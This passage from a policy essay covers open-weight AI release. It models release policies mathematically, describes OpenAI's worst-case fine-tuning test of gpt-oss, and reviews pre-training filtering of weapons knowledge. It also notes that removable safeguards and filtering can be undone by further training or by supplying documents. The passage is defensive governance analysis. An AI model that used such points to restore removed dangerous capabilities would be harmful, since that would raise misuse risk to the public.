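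### Commey's comparison of release policies

Commey turns some of these arguments into a mathematical model that compares four release policies. The developer can keep the weights and offer controlled access, give selected defenders a head start before publishing, publish at once with safeguards, or publish with minimal restrictions. The AI's potential users are sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic adversaries and defenders. Commey scores each policy by subtracting expected harm from benefits, with later years counting for less, and then subtracting a one-off loss because nobody can recall published weights.

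As in the previous section, λ is a group's chance per year of finding a substitute for the withheld model. Publication gives most to the groups least likely to have found one. If the capability is equally useful to everyone, the share of it that publication adds for a group after t years is:

share added = e^(−λt)

With Commey's baseline rates, the share after one year is 39% for sophisticated adversaries, 50% for defenders, and nearly 100% for opportunists who had no other route. Publication can therefore narrow the gap between defenders and the best-equipped adversaries while arming people who would otherwise have had nothing.

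A head start is useful only if defenders finish their work before an adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is:

chance = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here λ is the adversaries' rate. In the baseline, defenders need about five months on average and the best head start is 1.72 years, which gives them a 72% chance. If the defence takes two years on average, as a new vaccine might, the chance falls to 32%.

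Commey then scores the policies at the baseline and in 2,048 further runs with different values for thirteen inputs.

| Policy | Score at the baseline | Share of runs in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Head start for defenders, then publication | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate publication with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate publication, minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

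These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, as the paper emphasises, and are not probabilities. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of runs with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. It is also best more often when opportunistic misuse is costly, rising from 2.5% of runs in the lowest quarter of the cost range to 38.2% in the highest.

For weapons, the crucial input is the irreversible loss. Its baseline value for weights published with safeguards is 0.38, and it never exceeds 0.65 in the main set of runs. With the other inputs at their baseline values, controlled access becomes the best policy once the loss reaches a value between 1.1 and 1.2. Nobody has measured this loss. Someone who thinks a weapons-capable AI model might contribute to an epidemic could easily set it that high, while someone thinking about ordinary cybercrime would not. The policy model can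 show where people disagree, but it can't settle whether a government should allow a particular release.

Commey finds, more reassuringly, that even removable safeguards can be worth having, because some opportunists won't bother to remove them. The baseline assumes that safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce defenders' effectiveness by 13%. Both figures are illustrative, and these safeguards would not deter a determined group.

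### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, mentioned in the previous section, is an example of testing before an open release. The larger version has 117 billion parameters and, as Commey notes, runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Many more people could therefore run it than could run a model with trillions of parameters.

To simulate a well-equipped attacker, the researchers trained the model further on biological tasks, with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking challenges. The retrained model still performed worse than the closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both fields. In biology, it added little to what other open models could already do. OpenAI concluded that it could publish the weights.

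This is a much better test than checking whether the finished model refuses dangerous questions, because it examines what someone could do with the weights. Any law on pre-release testing should require something similar. The result is still only a lower limit on the risk, since an attacker might find a better approach than OpenAI's staff did, and later tools could make the same weights more useful. OpenAI had outside experts review the work, which partly offsets its interest in the outcome.

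Comparison with other open models is also a weak legal standard because it lets small increases add up. If each new model may be 5% more helpful to a weapon maker than the best public one, then after ten releases the best public model could be 63% more helpful, though no single release made much difference. A government should therefore set a fixed limit on how much a published model may help a weapon maker. Once someone else has published a model beyond that limit, officials could reasonably let others publish equally helpful models, since stopping them would achieve little.

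### Removing dangerous biology before training

A developer can also try to train a model that never learns the dangerous material. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments, described earlier, are the best public evidence that this works for language models. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. An automatic filter searched the documents for suspicious terms, and a second program checked those it flagged. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

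The filtered models resisted relearning the missing material when trained on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The researchers found this resistance more than ten times stronger than what they achieved with earlier methods applied after training. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' training data, so the computing would cost an attacker very little. The difficulty of finding or writing that much specialised text is probably the better protection.

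Another limit of filtering is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information they were given, such as a paper the user had found or a document retrieved from the web. This matters more as models gain tools. Larger models might also use the ordinary biology that remains to work out some of what the filter removed, and an experiment on models with 6.9 billion parameters is weak evidence about a model with 2 trillion.

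In 2025 Anthropic tried filtering out text about weapons of mass destruction and reported a more modest effect. The filtered model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell about a third of the way towards the score expected from guessing, with no significant loss on other tasks. The steps that Tencent and Moonshot took in late 2026 are a commercial counterpart for hacking abilities, but Ding and Anderson report no test of whether users could restore those abilities. A government should not accept a company's description of such changes without running that test.

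The results are less encouraging for models trained on genetic sequences. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), which examined models including Evo 2, found that further training could quickly restore some of the ability that Evo 2's developers had tried to leave out. It also found that even before further training, the published model retained some useful information about the excluded viruses. Filtering also conflicts with the purpose of some biological models, such as those for designing vaccines against human viruses, which have to learn about those viruses.

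A rule on publication could still reward filtering where it works. A company that wanted to publish a large general model could train it without the dangerous material and submit it for a worst-case test. If it also wanted a model for vaccine researchers, it could train a copy of the filtered model on the missing biology and keep that copy on its own servers. This might save it the cost of a second full training run. The published model would be less useful to some legitimate biologists, who would have to apply for access to the other one.
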